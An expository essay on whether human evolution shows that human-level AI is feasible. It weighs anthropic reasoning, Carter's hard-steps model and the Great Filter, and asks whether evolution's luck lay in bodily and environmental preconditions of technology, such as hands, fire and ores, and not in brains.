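# Non-cognitive preconditions of technology and what they imply about the difficulty of AI

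## The argument from human evolution to AI, and the difference between intelligence and technology

Non-cognitive preconditions of technology are features of a species' body, habitat, climate or resources that it needs to build a technological civilization (a society with metallurgy, industry and science) but that do not make it more intelligent. The usual example is dexterous hands. Other examples are controlled fire, life on land, a stable climate, domesticable plants and animals, and accessible fuels and ores.

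These conditions bear on artificial intelligence because of what philosophers call the evolutionary argument, which holds that engineers can probably build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. The main objection is that humans may owe their existence to enormous luck, and one success in a vast number of tries is poor evidence that a feat is easy. But the luck may have been in having what technology requires, such as thumbs and coal, rather than in evolving an intelligent brain. It is far from obvious that luck of that kind is evidence that AI is hard to build.

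### The evolutionary argument

Moravec (1976) gave an early statement of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay that grew out of his work on computer vision at Stanford. He argued that we shouldn't expect to find a device in nature if it is too difficult for human technology to build, and that if nature does contain a device, designing an equally good one can't be impossibly difficult. His comparison was with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone had an engine with enough power for its weight, and people outdid the birds within a few decades of the first successes. He thought that more computing power would make thinking machines possible, as more engine power had made aircraft possible.

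In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution did this, people can do it too "before long", by which he means within centuries. He bases the second premise on the idea that evolution works without foresight, so designers who have foresight should get there much faster. Chalmers admits that one could object that evolution "needed an enormous amount of luck". He responds by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who appeals to extraordinary luck has to deny the first premise rather than the second. This makes the argument tidier but doesn't settle how lucky evolution was.

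Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, took up exactly that point. They spelled the reasoning out in four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably manage it before too long.

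Shulman and Bostrom regard the first step as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on some confidence in engineers, which they point out has to come from outside the argument. Some support for it comes from Shulman's talk on the same material, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, which lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are hard for evolution and fairly easy for a modern civilization. He therefore treats the difficulty for evolution as an upper bound on the difficulty for engineers. If intelligence was easy for evolution, that suggests AI is easy too, but if it was hard for evolution, AI might still be easy.

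Shulman and Bostrom also consider a more literal version, in which engineers rerun natural selection on computers. They estimate that simulating 10<sup>25</sup> neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> floating-point operations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform 10<sup>16</sup>. Shortcuts would reduce the requirement, but they don't estimate by how much. This version also depends on the second premise, arguably more heavily, because if evolution produces intelligence on only a tiny fraction of planets, the engineers would have to simulate a vast number of them.

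### Why one success is weak evidence

The second premise can seem too obvious to need defending, since evolution produced humans on one planet in about four billion years. People correctly reason this way about other traits. For example, sonar evolved on Earth, so it is probably not extremely hard to evolve. If it were, a typical planet with observers would not have it.

Shulman's talk compares intelligence with sonar to show a flaw in the argument from human evolution to AI. Observers on a planet where sonar never evolved could notice its absence, but a planet where intelligence never evolved would have no observers. Any creature that asks how hard intelligence is to evolve will therefore find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however small the odds were. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only where the conditions for them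 were met.

The physicist Brandon Carter illustrated the logic with an example in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Someone losing wheat from his barn wants to know whether mice or rats are to blame, so he sets a trap and catches a mouse. But he used a mousetrap, which could hardly have caught a rat, so, as Carter put it, the experiment has failed to discriminate. Carter held that, in the same way, the existence of life on Earth is uninformative about whether life is common on habitable planets. He noted that Francis Crick had already proposed calling the contrary inference "the statistical fallacy".

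Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible worlds to show how much the effect could conceal. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one life-bearing planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> ever produces one. In either world, every civilization would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet.

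### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Whether that observation is worthless depends on an unsettled question in probability theory, which has two leading answers. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. Everyone knows the set-up but can see only their own room. You are one of these people, and your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

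The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from all the observers in your reference class, the set of observers you count yourself among. Suppose the class is everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. Under heads, everyone would find a number from 1 to 10, while under tails only ten in a thousand, or 1%, would. Finding a number in that range therefore favours heads by 100 to 1, so the probability of heads becomes 100/101. This answer depends on the reference class. If you count only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, the odds stay even.

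Other philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the rule that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so under SIA tails is 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number. Learning the number then favours heads by 100 to 1, so you end at even odds. Under SIA the choice of reference class also doesn't matter, as long as it includes everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from yours.

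The same reasoning applies if the rooms are planets. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that humans evolved does not by itself favor Hard Intelligence or Non-hard Intelligence, because every member of the class would observe that its own species had evolved under either hypothesis. Traits that observers can do without are still informative. If it is initially equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

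SIA instead favors non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10<sup>1000</sup>, because that hypothesis leads to 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many planets with observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom remark that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, a follower of SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. SIA is still compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though nothing remotely like one planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. This is because humans see no sign of aliens, and if intelligence had arisen early and everywhere, aliens might have colonized the Earth before humans could appear.

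For someone who accepts SIA, then, the evolutionary argument needs hardly any biology. Many people will find that suspicious. SIA also turns any non-zero credence in a universe with infinitely many observers like us into certainty, and Shulman and Bostrom concede that drawing such strong empirical conclusions from nearly a priori grounds may seem objectionable. Under SSA, the details of natural history matter a great deal.

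### What octopuses, crows and elephants show

The most useful detail is convergent evolution, the independent appearance of the same trait in separate lineages. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the ancestors of whoever is asking, not that it also evolved in another lineage.

Moravec had already argued from convergent evolution in 1976, and Shulman and Bostrom strengthened the inference. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have large central nervous systems, good memories and some use of tools. The line to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Elephants, whose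 line separated about 100 million years ago, use tools and can pass the mirror test for self-recognition. Evolution therefore reached complex learning and tool use several times from that wormlike ancestor, so those abilities can't be exceedingly hard to reach from there. One's total credence that intelligence is hard is the sum of one's credences in the particular ways it could be hard, and this evidence lowers that sum by ruling out many of them.

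Convergent evolution doesn't rule out every lucky step on the way to intelligence. The animals' wormlike common ancestor already had neurons, and nervous systems may themselves have been a fluke. Less visible traits in that ancestor could have mattered too. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all of them use opsin proteins that the common ancestor already had. It is also unclear whether brains like these could be extended to human-level intelligence. Chess programs beat people with algorithms that don't extend to much else, and a crow's brain might be limited in the same way.

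The larger gap in the evidence from convergence is between crows and humans, since no other lineage has robustly reached the human level. The absence of a second case does not necessarily show that this last stretch is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent any others from following. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that human-like intelligence could have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that humans then "pulled up the ladder" by taking over the niche. They acknowledge that whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals extinct is still in dispute. The dates of evolutionary milestones give the argument some separate support. A hard step is one with an expected waiting time longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life, and Shulman and Bostrom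 infer from the dates that at most one fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Even one such step would seriously weaken the second premise if it was a step in cognition.

In a footnote to their paper, they observe that pre-emption might fail if most intelligent species could not manipulate the world well enough to produce technology. An intelligent species without hands would not displace its rivals, so one might expect several such species to coexist. Most of the clever animals on their list can grip things with a beak, a trunk or eight arms; the possible exceptions are whales and dolphins. Moravec, relying on anecdotes and a few controlled experiments, thought dolphins were as good as people at many kinds of problem solving. He even allowed that humans might not be the most individually intelligent animals, only the ones that had accumulated the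 most culture. If he was even roughly right, high intelligence has already evolved on Earth without producing technology.

### Intelligent observers and scientific civilizations

Much of the literature conflates intelligence with technology, a habit that goes back to Carter. In a 1983 paper, he argued from our late arrival that beings like us are very rare. He was estimating how long evolution would typically need to produce "'intelligent observers', in the form of a scientific civilization such as our own", so his conclusion was about civilizations. Yet he described this development as intellectual when he introduced his model, and he named two steps that might have been truly improbable, the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. The timing argument applies equally to any rare event that had to happen before a scientific civilization could arise, whether or not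 it involved the brain.

Mills and colleagues point out that Carter switched between the emergence of civilization, of intelligent observers and of intelligent life, though the origins of human civilization and *Homo sapiens* are distinct events. Later authors did little to separate them. Some researchers who search for extraterrestrial signals define intelligence as the ability to build radio telescopes, which is reasonable for their purpose but doesn't help us estimate how hard it is to make a mind. Shulman and Bostrom also conflate intelligence with technology when they restate Carter's argument. They rule out the possibility that "technological civilizations" evolve quickly, then conclude a few lines later that "intelligent life" was improbable.

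A made-up example shows how treating technology as a measure of intelligence can mislead. Suppose that one life-bearing planet in a million produces a technological civilization. This could be because only one in a million ever evolves human-level minds, and all of those minds go on to build industry. Or one planet in ten could evolve such minds, but only in one in a hundred thousand of those cases do they also have the hands, dry land, climate and ores they need to build industry. The number of civilizations is the same either way, and so is what any one of them would observe. But human-level intelligence is very hard to evolve in the first case and common in the second.

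Writers have suggested before that a clever species might lack the means to build anything. *Xenology*, an introduction to the study of extraterrestrial life, reports that several writers had ruled out a technical civilization of birds because birds have wings instead of hands. *Xenology* rejects this argument, but the argument depends on treating intelligence and technology as separate achievements.

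Shulman and Bostrom come close to drawing the consequence for AI. They include the layout of the Solar System and the geology of the Earth among the things that selection effects might conceal, and comment that luck in geology seems unlikely to correspond to any serious problem for an AI designer. They also note that engineers with electrical power do not need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. They do not extend the point to hands, fire or domesticable animals. Some of those are harder to classify than geology, because a hand or a cooking fire may have helped to shape the brain that used it. This leaves open what would follow for AI if a rare step did stand between animal life and technological civilization, and it lay in hands, fire, land, climate or resources.

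## How many hard steps the dates of evolution allow

The dates of evolution limit how many rare steps could have led to technological civilization, and how close together they could have come. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion more, so humans appeared when roughly four fifths of the available time had gone. Carter thought this near-coincidence needed explaining, because the pace of evolution has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star. If evolution typically needed much less time than the Sun provides, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it typically needed about the same time, the match would be a fluke. He concluded that it typically needs far longer, so that most planets like ours never produce a civilization and the few that do tend to do so late. This reasoning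 relies on the Self-Sampling Assumption.

### Carter's model

Suppose that a civilization requires n hard steps in a fixed order, and that each step, once its turn comes, has a small constant chance per year of happening, λ<sub>1</sub> for the first step, λ<sub>2</sub> for the second and so on. The chance that a single hard step happens within a time t is about λ<sub>1</sub>t. For two steps the chance is about λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>t<sup>2</sup>/2, because both have to happen and only half of the possible pairs of dates put them in the right order. For n steps it is about λ<sub>1</sub>λ<sub>2</sub>…λ<sub>n</sub>t<sup>n</sup>/n!, which grows as t to the power n. Doubling the time therefore doubles the chance if there is one step, and multiplies it by 32 if there are five.

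Only the successful planets have anyone to look at the dates. To find when successes happen, divide the chance of finishing by time t by the chance of finishing by T. The rates and the factorial cancel, which leaves a very simple formula:

Share of successes that finish by time t = (t/T)<sup>n</sup>

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) derives from this model an average finishing time of nT/(n+1) and an average gap between hard steps of T/(n+1). The steps are like n darts thrown at random at a line of length T, which cut the line into n+1 pieces with the same average length. The last piece runs from the final hard step to the end of habitability, so the time the Earth has left should be about as long as a typical gap between hard steps.

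*Must Early Life Be Easy?*, a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, illustrates this with an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to pick five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations have failed. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The picker has only one hour for all five, and you hear only about successes. In one such success the times might be 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The first two are close to the expected times for the easy locks. The other three are nearly the same, though one of those locks is a hundred times as hard as another. Carter's formula gives about a quarter of an hour for each of the three hard locks and for the time left over. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would look no different. From the times in successful runs, you can therefore tell which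 locks were easy, but very little about how hard the hard ones were.

### The numbers for the Earth

Shulman and Bostrom take T to be 5.5 billion years. If success came at 80% of T, 1.1 billion years remain. With five hard steps, the expected remaining time would be 5.5/6, or about 0.9 billion years, which fits well. With seven, it would be about 0.7 billion years, and only 0.8<sup>7</sup>, or 21%, of successes would come as early as ours.

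| Hard steps (n) | Expected gap, billion years | Successes that come by 80% of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 33% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |

This is strong evidence against dozens of hard steps but only weak evidence for choosing among smaller numbers. The probability density for finishing at exactly 80% of T is proportional to n × 0.8<sup>n−1</sup>, which is highest for four or five steps and about half as high for one step or twelve.

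The estimate also depends on T. In 1983 Carter assumed that the Sun would keep the Earth habitable for about 10 billion years in all, which put humans near the middle and suggested one or two hard steps. By 2007 he had concluded from climate research that only about a billion years remained, and he raised the estimate to between four and eight. The modeling that Mills and colleagues cite gives a remaining time of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years. At the upper end, humans arrived about 70% of the way through, and the best fit falls to about three steps. Shulman and Bostrom note that some other disaster might have ended the Earth's habitability for large animals much sooner than the Sun will, and a shorter remaining time would allow more hard steps.

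### Room for one hard step since the chimpanzees

The limit on recent steps is much firmer. Suppose the last hard step finished just now, in geological terms. The other n−1 steps then fall at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees are only 0.14% of that time. With n = 5, the chance that one of the other four steps fell in those six million years is about four times 0.14%, or 0.5%.

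This result is useful even if n is unknown. With twelve hard steps, the chance is still only 1.5%. Raising it to 10% would take about 78 hard steps, and then only about one success in 36 million would come as early as ours. The chance is smaller for any shorter stretch, such as the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

The model therefore makes it very unlikely that the human line contains more than one hard step. Language and the control of fire, for example, were probably not both hard steps. There may also have been none in the human line, since the last hard step could have come long before the first apes.

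A weakness of this argument is that it assumes hard steps are permanent. Shulman and Bostrom consider that a catastrophe, such as an asteroid bombardment, could wipe out the organisms that have taken a step, so that the step would have to happen again. If that happened often, the next step would have to follow quickly, and successful histories would show hard steps bunched together. They think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer wait also gives the next step more chances to happen. But an ability found in only one species of ape is much easier to lose than cells with nuclei, which exist all over the planet. The 0.5% figure is probably less reliable for such an ability than for older and more widespread traits.

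### Steps that leave no trace in the dates

Carter's model has only one kind of obstacle in it. Hanson, in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog, distinguishes four kinds of step:

- In an enabling step, something in the surroundings changes and makes the next development possible.
- In a delay, a process has to run for a roughly fixed time.
- In a try-try step, life keeps searching for a rare solution, with a constant chance of success per unit of time. Carter's hard steps are try-try steps with very long expected waits.
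- In a try-once step, things settle permanently into one state, and there is only some chance that it is the right one.

A delay lowers the number of hard steps that the dates allow. Suppose evolution had to wait two billion of the 5.5 billion years for some slow chemical process. That leaves 3.5 billion years for the hard steps, of which 2.4 billion, or 69%, have passed. The chance that seven hard steps would finish this early falls from 21% to 7%. Waiting for an enabling change has the same effect if the change comes at a roughly fixed time.

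A try-once step has no effect on the limit. Suppose that a civilization needs continents and that only one otherwise suitable planet in a million has them. The chance of finishing by any time t, including T, is then a millionth of what it was. The millionth cancels when you divide the chance for t by the chance for T, so the formula is still (t/T)<sup>n</sup>. The same is true of any fixed condition, meaning one that is settled once for a planet or lineage. There could be fifty such conditions, each very improbable, and the dates of evolution would look the same. We can't learn from the dates whether continents or ores are rare, so we would need evidence from geology or other planets.

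Some of the hidden luck could lie in brain design rather than geology. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly and reliably, but the first design to appear takes over every niche and keeps better designs out. If only a few designs can ever lead to human-level intelligence, most planets get stuck with the wrong one. The lucky planets would show the same dates as if no luck had been involved. Like the continents, the first design is a single trial. Hanson calls steps of this kind "first or never" in *Two Types of Future Filters*, another post on his blog, and finds it hard to imagine any in the last half billion years. If he is right, most of the single trials were over before there were animals on land.

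### How improbable the steps may have been

Carter's formulas help to count hard steps but don't give their difficulty, because the rates cancel. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues instead chose a list of steps in advance and estimated the average waiting time for each. Their longest list has four steps: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, and human language and intelligence. In their main four-step calculation, the Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and stays habitable for 5.2 billion years in total. The calculation dates the steps, in order, to 3.8, 1.8 and 1.2 billion years ago and about now.

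They used Bayesian statistics, which start from a spread of initial probabilities and revise them using data. Since nobody knows even roughly how long these steps take on average, they treated every order of magnitude as equally likely, from about the time a fast bacterium needs to divide up to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. For each set of average times, they calculated the probability of the actual dates and divided it by the probability that all the steps finish before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. This division corrects for the fact that nobody exists to observe the cases where the steps don't finish in time.

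After the correction, the dates are still good evidence against very short average waits, since a step that took a billion years is unlikely to have an average wait of a hundred million years. But they are no evidence against very long average waits, because the probability of the observed dates levels off at a constant above zero as the average waits grow.

In the four-step version, 18% of the initial probability was on waiting times that give a planet like the Earth a better than 1% chance of completing all the steps. After updating on the dates of evolution, that fell to 0.03%. The probability on waiting times that give a better than one in 10<sup>12</sup> chance fell from 39% to 1.4%. Even with only two steps, the origin of life and intelligence, the probability on waiting times that give a better than 1% chance fell from 42% to 2.6%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that intelligent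 life is exceptionally rare, assuming that it needs similar transitions elsewhere.

How rare intelligent life is depends heavily on the longest average wait the researchers allow for each step. The dates fit an average wait of 100 billion years about as well as one of 10<sup>10</sup> billion, so only the initial assumptions determine how seriously to take the larger figure. The researchers acknowledge this and calculate that, in a three-step version, they would have to cap each average wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that a planet like ours has a better than 10% chance of producing intelligent life. They think such a cap is unreasonably low. To expect intelligent life on planets like ours, one would need a reason to think that none of these steps takes much longer than the age of the universe.

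They also tried a version in which low oxygen initially prevented the later steps. In this version, vertebrates could not move onto land until 800 million years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until they had done so, 340 million years ago. Fast rates became more likely, but over 60% of the probability remained on a chance below one in 10<sup>12</sup>. Adopting the Self-Indication Assumption makes much more difference, because it rules out the extremely slow rates.

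Like Carter's argument, the calculation doesn't test whether the rare part was cognitive. The numbers would be essentially the same if the final step were labeled a better hand, the control of fire or the start of farming.

### A history without hard steps

Mills and colleagues, writing in *Science Advances* in 2025, think that Carter too quickly dismissed the possibility that humans arrived much later than evolution intrinsically required. Carter had written that it was hard to see why this should have happened, but they reply that geologists can easily think of reasons. On their account, the Earth's surface passed through a series of states, each of which made new kinds of life possible, and those kinds evolved fairly soon afterwards.

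Their main example is oxygen. The air contained practically none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen did not settle near its modern level until about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen, and open fires need more than that. By this measure, the atmosphere has suited humans for only the last 9% or so of the Earth's history. The rise of oxygen may have been more or less inevitable once oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved. In some models, the gas took no more than about 100,000 years to overwhelm the chemicals that absorbed it, while in others it took hundreds of millions.

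Carter had already replied to a version of this objection in 2007. If the Earth became suitable only about a billion years ago and has about a billion years left, humans arrived halfway through a much shorter window, which brings the estimate back to one or two hard steps. But Carter doubted that anything outside biology had determined when the Earth became suitable. Following the paleontologist William Schopf, he suggested that sexual reproduction had led to a great diversity of organisms, and that the burial of more carbon in their remains had left more oxygen in the air. The rise in oxygen would then have depended on sexual reproduction, which could itself have been a hard step. Mills and colleagues also think that life produced the oxygen, so they and Carter disagree about whether the biology behind it was improbable.

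The usual reason for thinking so is that steps such as the origin of complex cells seem to have happened only once. They reply that the first lineage to take a step may have kept others from following, as they suggest humans did, or that other cases may have died out and left no trace. For example, the ancestors of algae and plants acquired their photosynthetic compartments by taking in bacteria over a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this was unique. Then biologists found an amoeba, *Paulinella chromatophora*, whose ancestors did much the same thing independently only about 100 million years ago. It has just two known photosynthetic relatives. If all three had lived and died out in the Precambrian, no paleontologist would recognize them as a second case.

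Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They propose to test their alternative by working out what environment each step required and when the Earth first provided it. They also suggest looking at planets around other stars, because if there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich atmospheres and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough.

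Hanson grants that any one of the known steps might have waited for the right environment, but he finds it hard to believe that this explains the whole pattern. The five steps on Mills and colleagues' working list came on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the Earth has about a billion years left. Hard steps would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, which Hanson thinks would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence.

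The spacing between the steps is weaker evidence for hard steps than it looks. Carter settled on six steps partly because that number matched the intervals in the fossil record, so the match isn't independent evidence. The gaps are also more regular than random waiting should produce. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, the model gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion years for each gap, while Mills and colleagues report 0.2 to 0.4 billion years for their list. The similarity between the time left and the time already used is a better reason to believe in hard steps, but it is a single observation.

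Explaining it doesn't require many hard steps, either. Hanson points out that the two accounts can be combined by applying Carter's model to the time left after subtracting the delays and the waits for a suitable environment. If those took up 3.3 of the 5.5 billion years, a single hard step would on average come halfway through the remaining 2.2 billion, which is about now.

His other objection concerns the absence of visible civilizations elsewhere in space. In *The Great Filter* (1998) he gave that name to all the improbabilities between dead matter and a civilization visible across space. He now estimates that expanding civilizations arise only about once per million galaxies. If none of the steps so far was hard in Carter's sense, most of that improbability must lie in single trials or in something that stops civilizations after they reach our level. Mills and colleagues do mention single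 trials, such as the Earth's initial mass, composition and distance from the Sun, but they can't think these are very improbable if they expect technology to be common on Earth-like planets. If such trials were improbable enough to explain why we see no other civilizations, the luck behind human civilization would lie mostly in the properties of our planet, unless it lay in an early accident of brain design like the one Shulman and Bostrom describe.

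## What a hard step outside cognition changes in the argument

A bodily step and a cognitive step could both have been hard, so evidence that a bodily step was hard does not by itself make a hard cognitive step less likely. Such evidence helps the evolutionary argument only if we already have some idea of how many hard steps there were. If we know there was at least one, the bodily step could be that one, and if we know there was at most one, then no other step was hard.

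### An example with two steps

Suppose that two steps came late in the human line. One was cognitive, such as symbolic language, and was hard with probability 0.5. The other was bodily, such as a better hand, and was hard with probability 0.2, independently of the first. (These numbers and the calculations from them are illustrative and come from no published source.) Then the probability is 0.1 that both steps were hard, 0.4 that only the cognitive step was, 0.1 that only the bodily step was, and 0.4 that neither was.

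If we now learn that the bodily step was hard, two possibilities remain, each with an initial probability of 0.1. The cognitive step was hard in one of them, so the probability that it was hard is still 0.5.

The result changes if we knew beforehand that at least one of the steps was hard. That rules out the case where neither was, and the remaining cases have a total probability of 0.6. The cases where the cognitive step was hard make up 0.5 of that 0.6, so its probability of being hard starts at 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. Learning that the bodily step was hard lowers it to 0.5, because the bodily step is then enough to explain why at least one step was hard.

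If we instead knew that at most one step was hard, that would rule out "both", and the probability that the cognitive step was hard would start at 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Learning that the bodily step was hard would then lower it to nearly 0.

| Known beforehand | Chance that the cognitive step was hard | If the bodily step turns out hard | If the bodily step turns out easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
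| At least one was hard | 0.83 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| At most one was hard | 0.44 | near 0 | 0.50 |
| Exactly one was hard | 0.80 | near 0 | 1.00 |

The last column is a problem for defenses of the evolutionary argument that appeal to bodily luck. If some late step had to be hard, then discovering that hands or fire were easy to get makes it more likely that the hard step was in the brain.

Real evidence will rarely settle whether a step was hard. If it only raised the probability that the bodily step was hard from 0.2 to 0.5, the probability that the cognitive step was hard, given that at least one step was, would fall from 0.83 to 0.67.

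### When two steps compete for one place

The dates of evolution indicate that at most one late step was hard. If there were five hard steps, there is about a 0.5% chance that a second one fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. In the example, if a bodily step in that period was hard, the probability that the cognitive step was also hard is therefore about 0.5%.

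A second hard step is more likely over a longer period. By the same calculation, the chance of one is about 5% for the last 60 million years and about 25% for the last 300 million. A hard step in the hands of early primates would therefore make one in the human brain unlikely, but a hard step in the first land vertebrates would still leave a substantial chance of one.

Fixed conditions have no effect on the dates, so they do not compete for the one place for a hard step. If only one planet in a million turned out to have continents, the dates would give us no reason to lower the probability of a hard cognitive step. The discovery could affect that probability only by helping to explain why civilizations are rare.

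Two recent papers propose competing candidates. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) considers the genetic code and symbolic language as the main obstacles. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026) applies the hard-steps model to the Industrial Revolution, which it dates to about 1700, and suggests that this may have been the Great Filter. Language and the Industrial Revolution are so close together in time that they are very unlikely to both be hard steps in Carter's sense. If the Industrial Revolution was the hard one, that is somewhat encouraging for AI designers, because people in 1600 already had the same brains as people in 1800.

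A single hard step could also be partly cognitive and partly bodily. Hanson suggested in 1998 that the last hard step might have required large brains and good hands to appear together in the same animal. Suppose one lineage in a thousand evolves a large enough brain and one in a thousand evolves good enough hands. If the two are independent, only one in a million has both, but an AI designer would need to worry only about the factor of a thousand that comes from the brain.

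Brains and hands may well not be independent. If natural selection favors large brains only in animals that can use tools, then the rarity of good hands is evidence that large brains are rare too, rather than a competing explanation for why technology is rare. But large brains would then be rare because few animals have good hands, which is different from being hard to design.

### Evidence from the empty sky

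We see no civilizations elsewhere, which is one reason to think that at least one step was hard. Hanson pointed out that none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced a civilization that spread and visibly changed its surroundings. The Great Filter must therefore be very large.

The empty sky doesn't show that the improbable step came late. Hanson's list of steps begins with the right star system and ends with the colonization of space, and it puts brains and tools together in one entry, "Tool-using animals with big brains". Suppose we add an early step to the example, such as the origin of life, with a 0.9 probability of having been hard. Knowing that at least one of the three steps was hard now raises the probability that the cognitive step was hard only from 0.50 to 0.52. Learning that the bodily step was hard brings it back to 0.50. When an early step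 is this likely to have been hard, the empty sky gives us little reason to think the cognitive step was hard too, so learning about the bodily step changes little.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, reached a similar result with more realistic numbers, using the Drake equation. The equation estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of inhabited planets that develop intelligence. People usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues show how misleading this can be with a toy example that has nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If you use 0.1 for each, every star has a one in a billion chance of having a civilization. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has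 none is less than 10<sup>−43</sup>. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses its own ranges for the real factors and finds a 52% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe, before accounting for the fact that nobody has detected any aliens. Given these probabilities, the lack of detections is not surprising, so it can't be strong evidence for any further obstacle.

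They then find that the empty sky should mostly make us revise the factors we were most uncertain about. Their uncertainty about the origin of life has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. When they add the evidence that no civilization has settled our part of the galaxy, their median estimate for the fraction of suitable planets with life falls from 0.64 to 3 × 10<sup>−38</sup>. Their median estimate for the lifetime of a civilization stays at about a million years.

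This does not show that evolving intelligence is easy. Sandberg and colleagues let the fraction of inhabited planets that develop intelligence range only from 0.001 to 1, so in their model this step could make civilizations at most a thousand times rarer. They took that range from published guesses and call the factor highly uncertain. As a simplification, they put nearly all of the biological uncertainty into the origin of life. This barely affects their main result, that we could quite easily be alone, because that result depends on the total uncertainty about past obstacles.

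It isn't clear where hands would go in the Drake equation. A clever species that could never build a radio would count as intelligent but undetectable, so hands seem to belong in the detectability factor. Sandberg and colleagues let that factor range only from 0.01 to 1 and treat it as an obstacle ahead of us, but humans have already passed the obstacle of evolving hands.

### Dividing a filter among several factors

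Smaller numbers make it easier to see why the initial ranges matter. Suppose we knew that exactly one planet in a million gets through all the late steps, and that this fraction is the product of a cognitive factor and a bodily factor. We treat every order of magnitude within each factor's range as equally likely. The table gives each factor's average share, averaged over orders of magnitude.

| Range of the cognitive factor | Range of the bodily factor | Average cognitive share | Average bodily share |
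|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 to 100 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 100 | 100,000 | 10 |

The observation is the same in all three rows. Someone who starts out confident that either brains or hands are fairly easy will blame the other. If a third factor with a range of 1 to 1,000,000 were added to the first row, the average share of each factor would fall to 100.

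If the total is fixed, the more luck the body required, the less the brain did. In the first row, a bodily factor of 10,000 would leave a cognitive factor of 100. But we can infer only a minimum for the filter from the empty sky. If we know only that the two factors multiply to at least a million, the average for the cognitive factor rises from 1,000 to 10,000. Learning that the bodily factor alone was a million brings it back to 1,000. So the discovery removes the extra suspicion, based on the empty sky, that the brain required luck, but leaves whatever suspicion we had before.

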